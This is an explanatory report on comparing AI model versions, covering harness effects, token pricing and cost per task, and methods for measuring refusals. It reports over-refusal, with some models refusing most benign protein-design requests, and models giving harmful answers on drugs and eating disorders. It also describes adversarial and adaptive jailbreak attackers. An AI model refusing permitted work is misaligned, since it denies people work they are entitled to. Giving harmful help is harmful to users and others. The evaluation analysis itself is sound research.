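The critics were right about the June version, which seems to have called nearly every number composite and scored 51.1%, about the same as random guessing. They were too harsh on the March version, which did noticeably better than that. So accuracy on this task did fall, but by 33 points rather than 95.

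That still doesn't show that the June version had lost the ability. The prompt asked the model to think step by step, and Chen, Zaharia and Zou found that the June version followed this instruction less often. It might have done better with a prompt that got it to write out the steps. Testing that would again require running both versions with both prompts.

The study's programming test raised the same problem. The share of GPT-4's answers that ran directly as code fell from 52% to 10%, largely because the June version put formatting marks around the code. A test harness could remove the marks, so the fall is weak evidence that the model had become worse at programming. But software that ran the answers directly would have broken, which was a real loss for any company relying on it, even if a few lines of code could fix the problem.

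### What counts as the model's own ability

All these comparisons assume that the model has some ability independent of its set-up. That assumption is less clear when developers train a model together with the harness it will use. OpenAI trained gpt-oss with particular tools and a particular message format, and the model did badly when the benchmark's harness lacked them.

One answer is that the ability is in the weights and a good harness only brings it out, so a model's ability is the best result it can reach in any reasonable set-up. The gpt-oss case supports this view, because OpenAI had not changed the weights and it would be odd to call the model a worse programmer on the public leaderboard. The Center for AI Safety takes roughly this approach when it runs each model in its maker's strongest harness. The approach suits people who want to know what a model might do for a skilled user,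 including those who assess its dangers.

Nobody can try every set-up, so the best score so far is only a lower bound on what the model can do, and it can rise years after the release without any change to the model. It is also hard to tell whether a harness is bringing out an ability the model already has or supplying a new one. A calculator that does the arithmetic clearly supplies something. So does a critic that finds mistakes in the model's work, although the critic may be another copy of the same model.

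The other answer is that the ability belongs to the model and harness together. Training has adjusted the model's weights to the harness's tools, so removing them tests the model in conditions its developer never prepared it for, rather than isolating the model's own ability. Mazeika and colleagues expected closer integration of models and harnesses to produce better results, and the developers' own coding tools take that approach. A customer who buys both together has no reason to care how much each contributes.

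But many customers buy only the model. A company that puts it into its own software needs to know whether the gain will carry over, and a score for the model and harness together can't show that. Results from Artificial Analysis' common harness, Stirrup, are better evidence for that company, as long as Stirrup doesn't suit one version much better than the other.

People who disagree about the source of the gain can still agree on how to test it. If Fable 5.2 beats Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, Stirrup and in several other harnesses that Anthropic didn't use in training, the gain doesn't depend on one harness and it is fair to credit the model. If it does better only in Claude Code, customers who use Claude Code have a better product, but everyone else has reason to try the new version in their own software before paying for it.

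## Whether a lower price per token means a lower cost

What a customer pays for a new version depends only partly on its list price. Fable 5 came out at twice Opus 4.8's price per token, and a full run of the Intelligence Index also cost twice as much, $9,940 against $4,970, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much*. The two models must therefore have used about the same number of tokens. Google said that Gemini 3.5 Flash, from its smaller and faster line, often ran at less than half the cost of competing models, but it cost more to run on the index than Google's own Gemini 3.1 Pro, according to *Gemini 3.5 Flash Pairs Smarts With Speed*.

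### The parts of a bill

Developers charge different rates for different kinds of token. Uncached input is text that the model processes for the first time. Output is everything the model writes, including the reasoning before its answer, which customers pay for even when they can't see it.

Cached input matters most for agents because they work in many small steps, and the harness resends the whole conversation to the model at each one, including instructions, files and earlier results. To avoid reprocessing this text, the developer stores the processed version (a cache write) and reuses it at the next step (a cache read). According to ClaudeFast, a guide to Anthropic's products, a cache write on Fable 5.1 costs $12.50 per million tokens if the text is stored for five minutes and $20 if it is stored for an hour. A cache read costs $0.25 per million.

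Suppose an agent sends the same 100,000 tokens ten times. On Fable 5.1, this would cost $10 without caching. With a five-minute cache, it would cost $1.25 for the write and about 23 cents for the nine reads, or $1.48 in total. On Fable 5, where a cache read cost $1 per million tokens, the total would be $2.15. If the agent waits an hour for someone to answer a question, the cache expires and the next step incurs another write charge.

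Output, even with the reasoning included, can be less than half of the total. Willison (2026), in *99 posts tagged “llm-pricing”*, reproduces Artificial Analysis' breakdown of what it cost to run Gemini 4 Argon on the index at launch prices:

| Part of the bill | Cost | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Cache writes | $897 | 37% |
| Reasoning | $815 | 34% |
| Answers | $313 | 13% |
| Cache reads | $264 | 11% |
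| Uncached input | $118 | 5% |

Someone who estimated the output cost from the length of the answers would miss nearly three quarters of it.

Some customers also pay surcharges. Anthropic offers a fast mode for Fable 5.2 that runs up to 2.5 times as fast at double the price, and it charges 10% more to keep the work in the US. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI doubled the input price and raised the output price by half once a prompt passed 272,000 tokens, according to Epoch AI. Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's cheapest current model, costs five times as much above 100,000 tokens. An agent can easily pass these thresholds because its conversation grows with every step.

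Software that tracks spending can miscalculate costs. LiteLLM, a tool for managing requests to many models, normally looks up Fable 5.1's cache-read price in a list. If the price is missing, it uses the uncached price, which is 40 times as high.

People with a monthly subscription don't get a bill like this, but an expensive model uses up their allowance faster. When Fable 5 came out, Anthropic counted its use at double the Opus rate.

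### The same text can be more tokens

The amount of text in a token depends on the model's tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, and a developer can change the tokenizer between versions. If the new tokenizer splits the same page into more tokens, the page costs more at the same price per token.

Anthropic introduced a new tokenizer with Claude Opus 4.7. *Token Pricing / Reference*, a price list for developers, estimates that it produces about 35% more tokens for the same text than older Claude tokenizers. Opus 4.7's list price was $5 per million input tokens and $25 per million output tokens. If the estimate is right, the same text would cost as much as on an older Claude model priced at $6.75 and $33.75. The increase probably varies with the language and the kind of text, so a company should count the tokens in its own documents before relying on the 35% figure.

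A cost measured in dollars already includes this effect. Artificial Analysis uses the token counts each provider reports, which are normally the ones the customer pays for.

### Cost per task

To find what a job costs, multiply the number of tokens of each kind by its price, add the results and divide by the number of tasks:

cost per task = (uncached input × its price + cache writes × their price + cache reads × their price + output × its price) / number of tasks

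Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, gives typical figures for Fable 5.1 at medium effort on FrontierCode 1.1 in *Fable 5.1 in Devin and Why It’s Cheaper than Opus 5* (2026). Each task used about 3 million cached tokens ($0.77), 70,000 uncached input tokens ($0.84) and 21,000 output tokens ($1.07), for a total of $2.68. At $10 per million, the uncached tokens would cost only $0.70, so Cognition probably priced them as cache writes.

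If every price falls by 20%, the customer saves money only if the new version uses less than 25% more tokens, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. More generally, a rise in token use of c / (1 − c) cancels a price cut of c, so if the price halves, doubling token use cancels the saving. This rule assumes that all prices fall by the same share and that the mix of tokens stays the same.

OpenAI cut input and output prices by 20% between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. In Willison's test, which has each new model draw a pelican riding a bicycle, the cost of a drawing fell from 18.4 to 11.6 cents at high effort and from 33.9 to 17.7 cents at xhigh. But at max effort it rose from 63.2 to 88.7 cents, because the new version used about 75% more output tokens. Each figure is for a single drawing, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

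### When a blended price misleads

Artificial Analysis also publishes a blended price, which combines the separate prices into one number. It assumes that out of every ten tokens, seven are cache reads, two are uncached input and one is output. The calculation for the three Fables is:

| Price per million tokens | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cache reads | $1.00 | $0.25 | $0.20 |
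| Uncached input | $10.00 | $10.00 | $8.00 |
| Output | $50.00 | $50.00 | $40.00 |
| Blended | $7.70 | $7.18 | $5.74 |

The blended price roughly indicates the price level, but it doesn't reflect agents' token use well. On the Intelligence Index, Fable 5.2 used 28.3 billion input tokens and 275 million output tokens, so output was about 1% of the total rather than the blend's 10%. On Cognition's tasks, about 97% of the tokens were cache reads, and Fable 5.1 cost roughly 85 cents per million tokens overall, far below the blended $7.18.

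Blended prices can rank two models in the wrong order of cost. By the same calculation, Opus 5's blended price is about $3.85, just over half of Fable 5.1's. But Opus 5 cost $3.51 per task in Cognition's test, 31% more than Fable 5.1, because it read more cached tokens and each one cost twice as much.

The blended price also stays the same at every effort setting. On version 5.0 of the index, Artificial Analysis lists Fable 5.1 at $4.47 per task at low effort and $10.85 at xhigh, with a blended price of $7.20 for both.

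### Why Fable 5.1 cost both more and less than Fable 5

With Fable 5.1, Anthropic cut only the cache-read price. According to Thurrott's *Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, the company said the new version achieved the same results at much lower cost. Cognition found that the cost per task on FrontierCode fell by 54%, while the score rose slightly, from 62.8 to 63.6. But Artificial Analysis found that the cost per task on its index rose by 20% at max effort.

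Both sources also show what Fable 5.1 would have cost at the old cache-read price, which separates the effect of the price cut from the effect of using different amounts of tokens:

| | Intelligence Index, max effort | FrontierCode 1.1, medium effort |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | $3.14 | $5.84 |
| Fable 5.1 at the old cache price | $5.16 | $4.99 |
| Fable 5.1 at the new cache price | $3.76 | $2.68 |
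| Change from token use | +64% | −15% |
| Change from the price cut | −27% | −46% |
| Total change | +20% | −54% |

Most of the disagreement comes from token use. At max effort, Fable 5.1 wrote about 1.7 times as many output tokens as Fable 5, and Anthropic had not lowered the output price. At medium effort, it used fewer or cheaper tokens than Fable 5 on Cognition's tasks, so it would have saved money even without the price cut.

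The cut was also worth more to Cognition than on the index, because cache reads would have made up 62% of Cognition's bill for Fable 5.1 at the old price. On the index, a saving of $1.40 per task implies about 1.9 million cached tokens, which would have made up about 36% of the cost at the old price. Many of the index's tasks are single questions, with little earlier text to reuse.

Anthropic's claim is about reaching the same result, so the two versions can be compared at different effort settings. At xhigh, Fable 5.1 scored 65 on the index and cost $2.72 per task, which is three points more than Fable 5 at max for 13% less money. A lower setting that scored about 62 would presumably have saved more. The index therefore supports Anthropic's claim that the cost is lower, but a 13% saving is hardly "much lower cost". Moving Fable 5.1 from xhigh to max added one point and $1.04 per task, which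 would be poor value for most buyers.

The max-effort result is less typical because Fable 5.1 defaults to lower settings. According to ClaudeFast, the default is high effort through Anthropic's API and in Claude Code, and medium on the chat website. A company that moved from Fable 5 to 5.1 and kept the defaults had a good chance of paying less, but one that always chose max probably paid more unless its work relied very heavily on cached text.

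Cognition sells Devin, so it has a reason to advertise a large saving, but it expects users to save only 10–25% on real work, less than half the saving on the benchmark. It doesn't explain the difference. One likely reason is that Devin can give part of the work to cheaper models, whose prices didn't change. Pauses between messages may also let the cache expire more often than in a benchmark run.

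The 20% increase is somewhat uncertain. Artificial Analysis listed Fable 5 at $3.25 per task in June, $2.75 in July and $3.14 in September, while Anthropic's prices stayed the same. Artificial Analysis made small changes to the index over the summer, and it calculates costs from its latest measurements of each model's cache hit rate, so a listed cost can change without anyone repeating the test. Using July's figure for Fable 5 would make Fable 5.1 seem 37% more expensive. The September figures are the right ones to compare because Artificial Analysis published them together.

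### Fable 5.2: 20% cheaper per token, twice the cost at max

Anthropic cut Fable 5.2's input, output and cache-read prices by 20% each, so the 25% rule applies fairly well. Artificial Analysis reports that the model costs $26.54 per index task at max effort.

The text of Fable 5.1's page doesn't directly give the cost at max effort. The nearest figure is the $10.85 at the top of the page, which is for xhigh effort. According to the page, costs differ by up to 2.9 times between settings. The cheapest setting costs $4.47, so max effort probably costs about $13. The regrading between versions 5.0 and 5.0.1 of the index shouldn't affect the cost.

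Fable 5.2 therefore costs about twice as much per task as Fable 5.1 at max effort, though its score is also higher, at 65 compared with 49. Since its prices are 20% lower, it must have used roughly two and a half times as many tokens, if the mix of token types stayed about the same. A 25% increase would have been enough to cancel the price cut.

Most of the roughly sevenfold gap between the $26.54 for Fable 5.2 and the $3.76 listed for Fable 5.1 in September comes from changes to the index. On version 5.0 of the index, Fable 5.1 itself costs about $13 at max effort, though its prices haven't changed. The new tests are harder, and the averaging method is different. In June, Artificial Analysis divided the total cost by the number of tasks. It now calculates an average for each test and weights it by that test's share of the index.

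The method of averaging costs matters a lot when a few tasks are much more expensive than the rest. Suppose one test has 90 long projects that cost $50 each, and another has 3,000 short questions that cost 10 cents each. Dividing the total cost by the number of tasks gives $1.55 per task. Giving the two tests equal weight gives $25.05. The second figure is more useful to a company that runs long projects, but someone who mostly asks short questions shouldn't expect to pay that much for each.

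Customers can also avoid much of the extra cost by choosing a lower effort setting. Fable 5.2 cost more than six times as much per FrontierCode task at max effort as at high effort, according to the figures Franzen quotes. At a lower setting, Fable 5.2 may well match Fable 5.1's index score of 50 for less than $10.85, but the max-effort result can't show whether it does.

### What a finished job costs

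Cost per task counts failed attempts as well as successful ones. Dividing the total cost by the number of successes gives the cost per solved task. In Kryukov and Petrov's Ruby on Rails tests, GLM 5.3 Flash, a cheap model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, succeeded in 52 of 63 runs for $3.31 in total. That is 5.3 cents per run, or 6.4 cents per success. Grok 4.6 had the same success rate at about 15 times the cost, or roughly 95 cents per success.

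Because the two models succeeded equally often, this is also a comparison of cost at a fixed score. It is usually the fairest way to compare costs, because neither model gets credit for being cheap but worse. Artificial Analysis' index for coding agents has a similar case, where three models score within a point of each other:

| Model and effort | Harness | Score | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
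| Gemini 4 Neon, xhigh | Antigravity | 59 | $6.86 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, max | Claude Code | 58 | $12.61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2, xhigh | Claude Code | 58 | $15.47 |

A customer whose work resembles these tasks would have little reason to pay for Fable 5.2, but one with harder problems might, because equal scores on this test don't guarantee equal results on other work.

The price of the model is often a small part of the cost of a job, because someone has to check the result. In this invented example, each check takes ten minutes of a person's time at $60 an hour:

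| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Model cost per attempt | $2 | $3 |
| Success rate | 40% | 60% |
| Model cost per solved task | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| Cost per solved task, with checking | $30.00 | $21.67 |

Counting only the model bill, the two versions cost the same per successful task. With checking included, the new version is 28% cheaper, because the company pays for fewer checks of failed work. It would remain cheaper until its price reached $8 per attempt, four times the old version's price.

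These figures assume that a failed task has the same chance of success on the next attempt, which is often untrue. If the old version can't do certain tasks at all, retrying them only adds to the bill, and a person still has to do them. Suppose the company tries each of 100 tasks once, and a person then spends an hour on each failure. Including checks and repairs, the old version would cost $4,800 and the new one $3,700, even though the new one's model bill would be $100 higher.

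The same reasoning can justify using Fable 5.2 at max effort. It costs about $13.50 more per index task than Fable 5.1, which is equivalent to less than 14 minutes of someone's time at $60 an hour. If it saves more time than that on an average job, it is the cheaper model. The extra spending has no benefit on jobs that Fable 5.1 already does well.

The cost of mistakes that the checker misses is harder to estimate. Fable 5.1 gave more correct answers than Fable 5 on AA-Omniscience, but also more wrong ones. A single wrong figure in a contract could easily cost more than a year of tokens. A company should probably estimate this cost from its own past mistakes, since no benchmark can measure it.

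### Gemini 4 Neon

Kavukcuoglu (2026) says in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* that Google's model offers leading performance at a lower cost, and outside tests support the cost claim. Artificial Analysis measured a cost of $6.44 per index task for Neon at xhigh effort, 17% less than the $7.76 for Gemini 4 Carbon at high effort and standard prices. Neon scored one point higher, so the saving didn't come from worse results. It took about 21 minutes per task, compared with 36 for Carbon.

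Neon's token prices are 25% below Carbon's standard ones, so token use would have had to rise by 33% to cancel the cut. Neon used about 15% more output tokens. If use of every kind of token had risen by that much, the cost would have fallen by 14%, close to the measured 17%.

At high effort the saving was larger, with Neon matching Carbon's score at less than half the cost. Google's own figure for that setting is a 32% reduction, according to AiSeek's *Google introduces Gemini 4 Neon, ranked #3 overall at its xhigh level* (2026). The two figures may come from different tasks.

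The choice of Carbon price matters more. At the discounted rates, which were half the standard ones, Carbon would have cost $3.88 per index task. Neon cost 66% more than that at xhigh effort, but still slightly less at high effort. So a customer who switched from Carbon to Neon on launch day and chose xhigh paid more for nearly two weeks, and began to save only when Carbon's discount ended on 30 November.

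## How refusals of harmful and harmless requests are compared

A refused request produces no work at any price, so a version that declines more harmless requests is worse value even if its list price falls. A version that declines fewer harmful ones may be more dangerous. Tests of refusal therefore need both kinds of request. In this invented example, a tester sends a model 100 of each:

| | Refused | Answered |
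|---|---|---|
| Harmful request | 90 | 10 |
| Harmless request | 8 | 92 |

The safe-response rate is the share of harmful requests that the model meets without giving harmful help. If all ten answers in the top row were harmful, it is 90%. The over-refusal rate is 8%. Youden's J, a measure from medical testing, combines the two rows:

J = refusal rate on harmful requests − refusal rate on harmless requests

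Here J is 0.90 − 0.08, or 0.82. A perfect model scores 1, and a model that refuses harmful and harmless requests equally often scores 0.

| Model | Safe-response rate | Over-refusal rate | J |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Answers everything | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Old version | 90% | 8% | 0.82 |
| New version | 96% | 25% | 0.71 |

The developer could truthfully announce that the new version gives 60% fewer harmful answers, but customers would notice that it refuses three times as many harmless requests.

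J gives equal weight to both errors and doesn't account for how common each kind of request is. If 100 of 10,000 real requests were harmful, the new version would give six fewer harmful answers and refuse 1,683 more harmless requests. Those extra refusals could be justified if the harmful requests were about weapons, but would be far too many if they were about rude jokes. J doesn't measure how serious the harm is, so it is best to publish it alongside the two rates.

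### How testers arrive at a rate

A model's overall score depends heavily on which requests are written or collected for the test. Anthropic uses prompts from 16 areas of its usage policy in seven languages, while OpenAI draws on difficult conversations from real use. If a model scores 99% in 15 areas and 75% in the sixteenth, it averages 97.5% when all areas count equally. Dropping the sixteenth area would raise the average to 99% without making the model any safer.

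The tester must also choose between single messages and whole conversations. For conversations, Anthropic's policy experts describe a user's persona, aims and tactics, and Claude Opus 4.6 writes that user's messages. The results for Opus 5 on two sensitive subjects:

| Subject and access | Single harmful or risky messages, safe | Whole conversations, appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Child safety, API | 100% | 86% |
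| Child safety, claude.ai | 100% | 99% |
| Suicide and self-harm, API | 99.28% | 69% |
| Suicide and self-harm, claude.ai | 100% | 90% |

A conversation fails if the model behaves badly at any point, and "appropriate" may require more than avoiding harm, so the two columns aren't on the same scale. The single-message tests are of little use for comparing new versions on these subjects, because almost every recent Claude model scores close to 100%. The conversation tests leave more room for improvement, but their results are noisier. For example, Fable 5 scored 58% on self-harm through the API, with a 14-point margin of error, so Opus 5's 11-point lead could be due to chance.

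Then someone has to grade the answers, and many of them are neither a clear refusal nor full help. Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026), in *RefusalBench*, sorted 19 models' answers to questions about protein design into five classes:

| Class | Share of answers |
|---|---|
| Full help | 52.8% |
| Partial help, with caveats or omissions | 15.8% |
| Indirect refusal, such as answering a different question | 1.1% |
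| Direct refusal | 29.1% |
| No usable answer | 1.3% |

Counting direct and indirect refusals gives a refusal rate of 30.2%. Adding the other two classes that fall short of full help raises it to 47.3%. The paper also defines its main measure in two ways, including indirect refusals in the results section but unusable answers in the methods section. Both definitions give nearly the same result here because the two classes are small, but the difference could matter for a model that often changes the subject.

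### How far to trust the grader

Weidener and colleagues used three AI judges from companies whose models were not in the original test, and took the majority verdict. The judges agreed well, averaging 0.887 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. All three gave different labels on only 2.0% of answers, and nearly all of those disagreements were about the kind of refusal. For an NVIDIA model they added later, they used only two judges, one from the original three and a new one from Meta.

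Agreement among the three judges doesn't prove they were right, since all three could make the same mistake. A human expert reviewed only a tenth of the disputed answers, or about 26 of the more than 12,000 graded.

A simpler grader searches the start of each answer for typical refusal phrases. On a sample of 150 answers, it matched the judges' verdicts 97.3% of the time. It missed four refusals, all of them hedged. That is accurate enough for counting refusals, but a phrase search doesn't show whether an answer without such phrases is dangerous.

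Even a good grader can give misleading results when harmful answers are rare. Suppose 3% of a model's answers are harmful, and the grader catches 90% of those but also wrongly flags 1% of the safe ones. It will report that 3.7% are harmful. If the next version is equally safe but writes longer answers, and the grader wrongly flags 2% of the safe ones, it will report 4.6%, a rise of about one percentage point even though the true rate is still 3%.

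A tester can check the automated grader by having people grade a sample of both versions' answers without knowing which version wrote them. The sample should include answers the grader passed as well as those it flagged, because checking only the flagged ones would not reveal harmful answers the grader missed.

### From counting refusals to judging answers

Developers increasingly ask whether an answer was safe, whether or not the model refused. Someone who asks how to lose weight dangerously fast, for example, may get more good from an explanation of the risks and an offer of help than from a flat "no". The change can reverse a comparison. In this invented example, each version gets 100 harmful requests:

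| | Refusal | Safe answer | Harmful answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 95 | 0 | 5 |
| New version | 60 | 37 | 3 |

The refusal rate falls from 95% to 60%, while the safe-response rate rises from 95% to 97%. Comparing the old version's refusal rate with the new version's safe-response rate would give a meaningless trend. For models like these, the first term of J has to be the safe-response rate instead.

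Developers have also changed how they describe these tests. In the card for Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic said its test measured the model's "ability to refuse" and reported a score of 98.76%, up from 97.27% for Opus 4. The card for Opus 5 says the same kind of test measures how reliably a model "declines or safely redirects" harmful requests. An older OpenAI metric, "not_unsafe", checked whether the output was unsafe. OpenAI's current safe completion rate also covers the model's actions, which matters because an agent could send a harmful email and then refuse the request in its reply.

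xAI, the maker of Grok, has used a response rate, the share of harmful requests that the model answers. Lower is better on that measure, so readers have to turn it around before setting it beside the other two. Even then it isn't the same thing, because a model can answer a harmful request safely.

Grading the answer also gives a fuller picture of over-refusal, because a model can answer a harmless question while lecturing the user for asking it. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than earlier models to refuse harmless requests or to add excessive or judgmental caveats.

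### Anthropic's two sets of requests

Anthropic publishes both rates for several models on the same test. The figures in the card for Opus 5, released in July 2026, come from runs without the extra safeguards that Anthropic uses in production:

| Model | Safe-response rate, API | Over-refusal rate, API | Safe-response rate, claude.ai | Over-refusal rate, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 97.46% | 0.35% | 98.79% | 0.55% |
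| Sonnet 5 | 96.65% | 0.59% | 99.20% | 1.54% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 0.01% | 98.51% | 0.49% |
| Mythos 5 | 97.09% | 0.03% | Not available | Not available |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 0.09% | 98.54% | 0.47% |

Through the API, Opus 5 gave harmful answers to 3.66% of the harmful requests, compared with 2.54% for Opus 4.8. This 44% increase is a gap of 1.12 points, far larger than the published margins of 0.13 to 0.16 points. However, Opus 5 refused only about a quarter as many harmless requests as Opus 4.8. For every 10,000 requests of each kind, Opus 5 gave 112 more harmful answers and refused 26 fewer harmless requests.

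Anthropic's policy experts read the conversations and found that Opus 5 sometimes gave more practical detail than it should, mainly about illegal drugs and eating disorders, so the decline is not only due to the grader reacting to longer answers. They also found improvements, such as refusals that explained what was wrong with a request. A safe-response rate doesn't capture that improvement because the older model's flat refusals already counted as safe.

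On claude.ai, Anthropic adds a system prompt (standing instructions that the user doesn't see) with safety rules. Every model tested on both the API and claude.ai gave fewer harmful answers on claude.ai but refused more harmless requests. Sonnet 5 has the best safe-response rate on claude.ai but by far the worst over-refusal rate, and J calculated from these two rates puts it last of the four. Reasoning settings may explain some of the difference between the API and claude.ai, because Anthropic tested some models on the API both with and without reasoning, but tested Opus 5 on claude.ai only with it.

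Anthropic says Opus 5 has the best over-refusal rate on claude.ai of the models it reported. Its lead over Fable 5 is 0.02 points, with margins of error of 0.07 to 0.08, so the two are effectively tied. With rates this low, the harmless requests are probably too easy to separate the models. Anthropic had already included an experimental set of harder requests in the card for Opus 4.6.

The September card for Opus 5.5 reports another slight fall in the safe-response rate, again mostly on illegal drugs. Anthropic calls the overall safeguard results "broadly comparable" to Opus 5's, the same phrase it used in July to compare Opus 5 with Opus 4.8. Each description is fair on its own, but the rate has now fallen slightly twice in a row, and that trend is worth watching. In conversations, Opus 5.5 improved on biological weapons but got worse on surveillance and influence operations, so whether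 a release does better or worse also depends on the subject.

The trade-off is clearest in the tests of Opus 5.5 as an agent. It had a low refusal rate on malicious requests and the highest rate of help on harmless and dual-use security tasks (those useful for both attack and defence). The model may be more willing to help with everything and no better at telling the two kinds of request apart.

### When the categories change

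Comparisons across Anthropic's cards are much less reliable. *Section 8*, an outside summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview from April 2026, reports safe-response rates of 97.84% for that model and 99.27% for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview refused 0.06% of harmless requests, compared with 0.71% for Opus 4.6.

For that card, Anthropic added a category for illegal and controlled substances, split self-harm and eating disorders into separate tests, and merged two categories on child abuse. The new category accounts for nearly all of the 1.43-point gap between Mythos Preview, which failed more than 25% of the drug requests, and Opus 4.6, which failed fewer than 5%. If the set had 16 equally weighted categories, as in July, the drug category alone would account for at least 1.25 points.

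The comparison between the two models is fair because both were tested on the new category. But comparing Mythos Preview with an older card would mean comparing a test that included drugs with one that didn't.

Opus 4.6 gave harmful answers to 0.73% of harmful requests in April, and Opus 5 did so for 3.66% in July, a rate five times as high. Part of the difference may come from changes to the test, since Anthropic notes in the July card that scores for older models differ from earlier cards because of "routine evaluation updates". Only running Opus 4.6 on the July test would show how much of the increase came from the models.

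### OpenAI's Production Benchmarks and the selection effect

OpenAI warns in its card for Astra that scores from earlier cards "should generally not be considered directly comparable" with the new ones, because policies, graders and data change, so it reran older models for the comparison. This avoids mixing scores from different tests, but it can't correct for how OpenAI chose the requests.

The company built its Production Benchmarks around cases that its existing models handled poorly. Such cases are useful for improving a model, and easier tests had stopped showing differences between models. But these cases are less suitable for comparing a new model with the existing ones, because they were chosen from the existing models' failures.

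Suppose two models are equally safe. Each gives a harmful answer to 500 of 10,000 requests, and 250 of those requests defeat both. Their scores depend on which requests the tester keeps:

| Requests in the test | Number | Older model's safe-response rate | Newer model's safe-response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 10,000 | 95% | 95% |
| Those the older model failed | 500 | 0% | 50% |
| Those the newer model failed | 500 | 50% | 0% |
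| Those either model failed | 750 | 33% | 33% |

A developer that tested both models only on requests the older model had failed would find a 50-point improvement where there was none. This false improvement would be larger if the models shared fewer failures. Choosing requests equally from both models' failures removes it, but the resulting score of 33% doesn't measure how safe either model is in normal use.

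The older model's answers vary from one attempt to the next, so it may have failed some of the requests by chance and would score above zero if the developer tested it again. The developer could use that second score to measure how much of the apparent gain is due to chance. A second run would not remove the rest of the bias, which comes from requests the older model reliably fails.

How much this affects Astra's lead depends on when OpenAI collected the cases and which models had failed on them. If OpenAI collected them before GPT-5.6 Sol existed, neither Sol nor Astra supplied the failures, and the comparison between those two could be fair. If Sol's own failures went into the test, Sol starts at a disadvantage. OpenAI acknowledges that the error rates don't represent average traffic, but a reader could accept that and still assume the gap between the models is accurate.

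OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra is better than Sol at both handling unsafe requests safely and avoiding unnecessary refusals. Improvement on both is stronger evidence than improvement on one, because a model that had only become more cautious would have refused more harmless requests. The selection effect could still exaggerate the improvement on unsafe requests, and also the improvement on harmless ones if OpenAI collected those from earlier mistakes.

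### Fixed attacks and adaptive ones

The same bias is easier to see in OpenAI's fixed set of adversarial prompts, which try to trick a model into giving harmful help. OpenAI had other AI models write these prompts to defeat past GPT models, and it says the lower scores of GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are "expected" for this reason.

Half of the prompts in each test came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to produce training data. This guards against a different problem, that Astra might have learned to resist one attacker's habits without becoming safer in general. A high score on these prompts is good evidence that the training carries over to new attacks. But if this attacker also practised on older GPT models, its prompts still put those models at a disadvantage. Results on this half are therefore stronger evidence that Astra is robust than that it is more robust than Sol by a particular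 number of points.

OpenAI's tests with adaptive attackers largely avoid this bias. The attacker adjusts to the answers of the model under test, so each model faces attempts aimed at its own weaknesses. Astra also did better than earlier models in these tests, which used attackers quite different from those in training. Some bias could remain if OpenAI developed the attackers against its older models.

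This score counts a model as successful only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts. If a model gave unsafe help in 1% of attempts, and each attempt were independent, it would pass a test of 100 attempts only 37% of the time. A model with a rate of 0.5% would pass 61% of the time. Any report of this score therefore has to include the number of attempts, because the same two models would be half a percentage point apart on a single attempt and 24 points apart on 100.

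### Outside tests of over-refusal

XSTest, the first benchmark devoted to over-refusal, has 250 safe prompts that look unsafe and 200 unsafe ones for contrast. A typical safe prompt is a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. OR-Bench extended the idea to 80,000 prompts and tested 32 models. It found a rank correlation of 0.89 between safety and over-refusal, so models that refused more harmful requests usually refused more harmless ones too.

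That correlation is across different models, so it doesn't show that a new version refusing more harmful requests must also refuse more harmless ones. In Anthropic's API results for five models, the two refusal rates show no clear relationship. Both older tests also cover general topics, so they are of limited help to a laboratory checking whether a model will do its kind of work.

RefusalBench, from May 2026, has 141 prompts in 47 sets of three. Each set repeats one task with three different target proteins. The benign prompt uses a human protein with no security concerns, the borderline prompt uses one from a dangerous or high-priority pathogen, and the dual-use prompt uses one that is a toxin or comes from a tightly controlled organism. Weidener and colleagues gave each prompt to 19 models, five times per model. Overall refusal rates ranged from 0.1% for Llama 3.3 70B to 94.6% for Kimi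 K2.6.

| Model | Refused, benign | Refused, borderline | Refused, dual-use | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.20 | 3.0% | 54.0% | 81.7% | 0.79 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 33.3% | 91.5% | 100% | 0.67 |
| GPT-5.5 | 57.9% | 51.9% | 87.7% | 0.30 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.6% | 96.2% | 100% | 0.23 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 3.8% | 2.6% | 17.0% | 0.13 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 91.5% | 97.0% | 95.3% | 0.04 |

J compares the refusal rates for benign and dual-use requests. Kimi refused the most requests overall, but it refused both kinds at nearly the same rate. Grok ranked seventh for overall refusals and first on J.

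Opus 4.5 and 4.6 behaved almost identically, but Opus 4.7 newly refused 23 of the 141 prompts, 21 of them benign, and still refused everything Opus 4.6 had refused. Weidener and colleagues point out that Opus 4.7 was no better at catching dual-use requests, but this test could not have shown an improvement because Opus 4.6 already refused all of them. Detecting any benefit from the change would require harder requests.

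Weidener and colleagues measured a benign refusal rate of 76.6%, while Anthropic's table gives 0.35% for the next version, Opus 4.8. The models differ, but the tests differ far more. Anthropic's harmless requests cover 16 areas, while those of Weidener and colleagues all concern protein design. Anthropic also tested without its production safeguards, whereas Weidener and colleagues used the ordinary API, and 99.8% of the Claude refusals they recorded carried the same reason, safety policy. They conclude that their result describes Anthropic's whole service and not necessarily the model alone. For a biologist choosing an assistant, their figure deserves much more weight than Anthropic's, at least until someone repeats the test on current versions.

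The system prompt also affects the results. Weidener and colleagues tried four other system prompts with five models on a sample of 36 prompts. Results changed by at most 6.7 points for the two Claude models but by 26.7 to 86.7 points for the other three, more than enough to hide most differences between versions. The order of the providers stayed the same.

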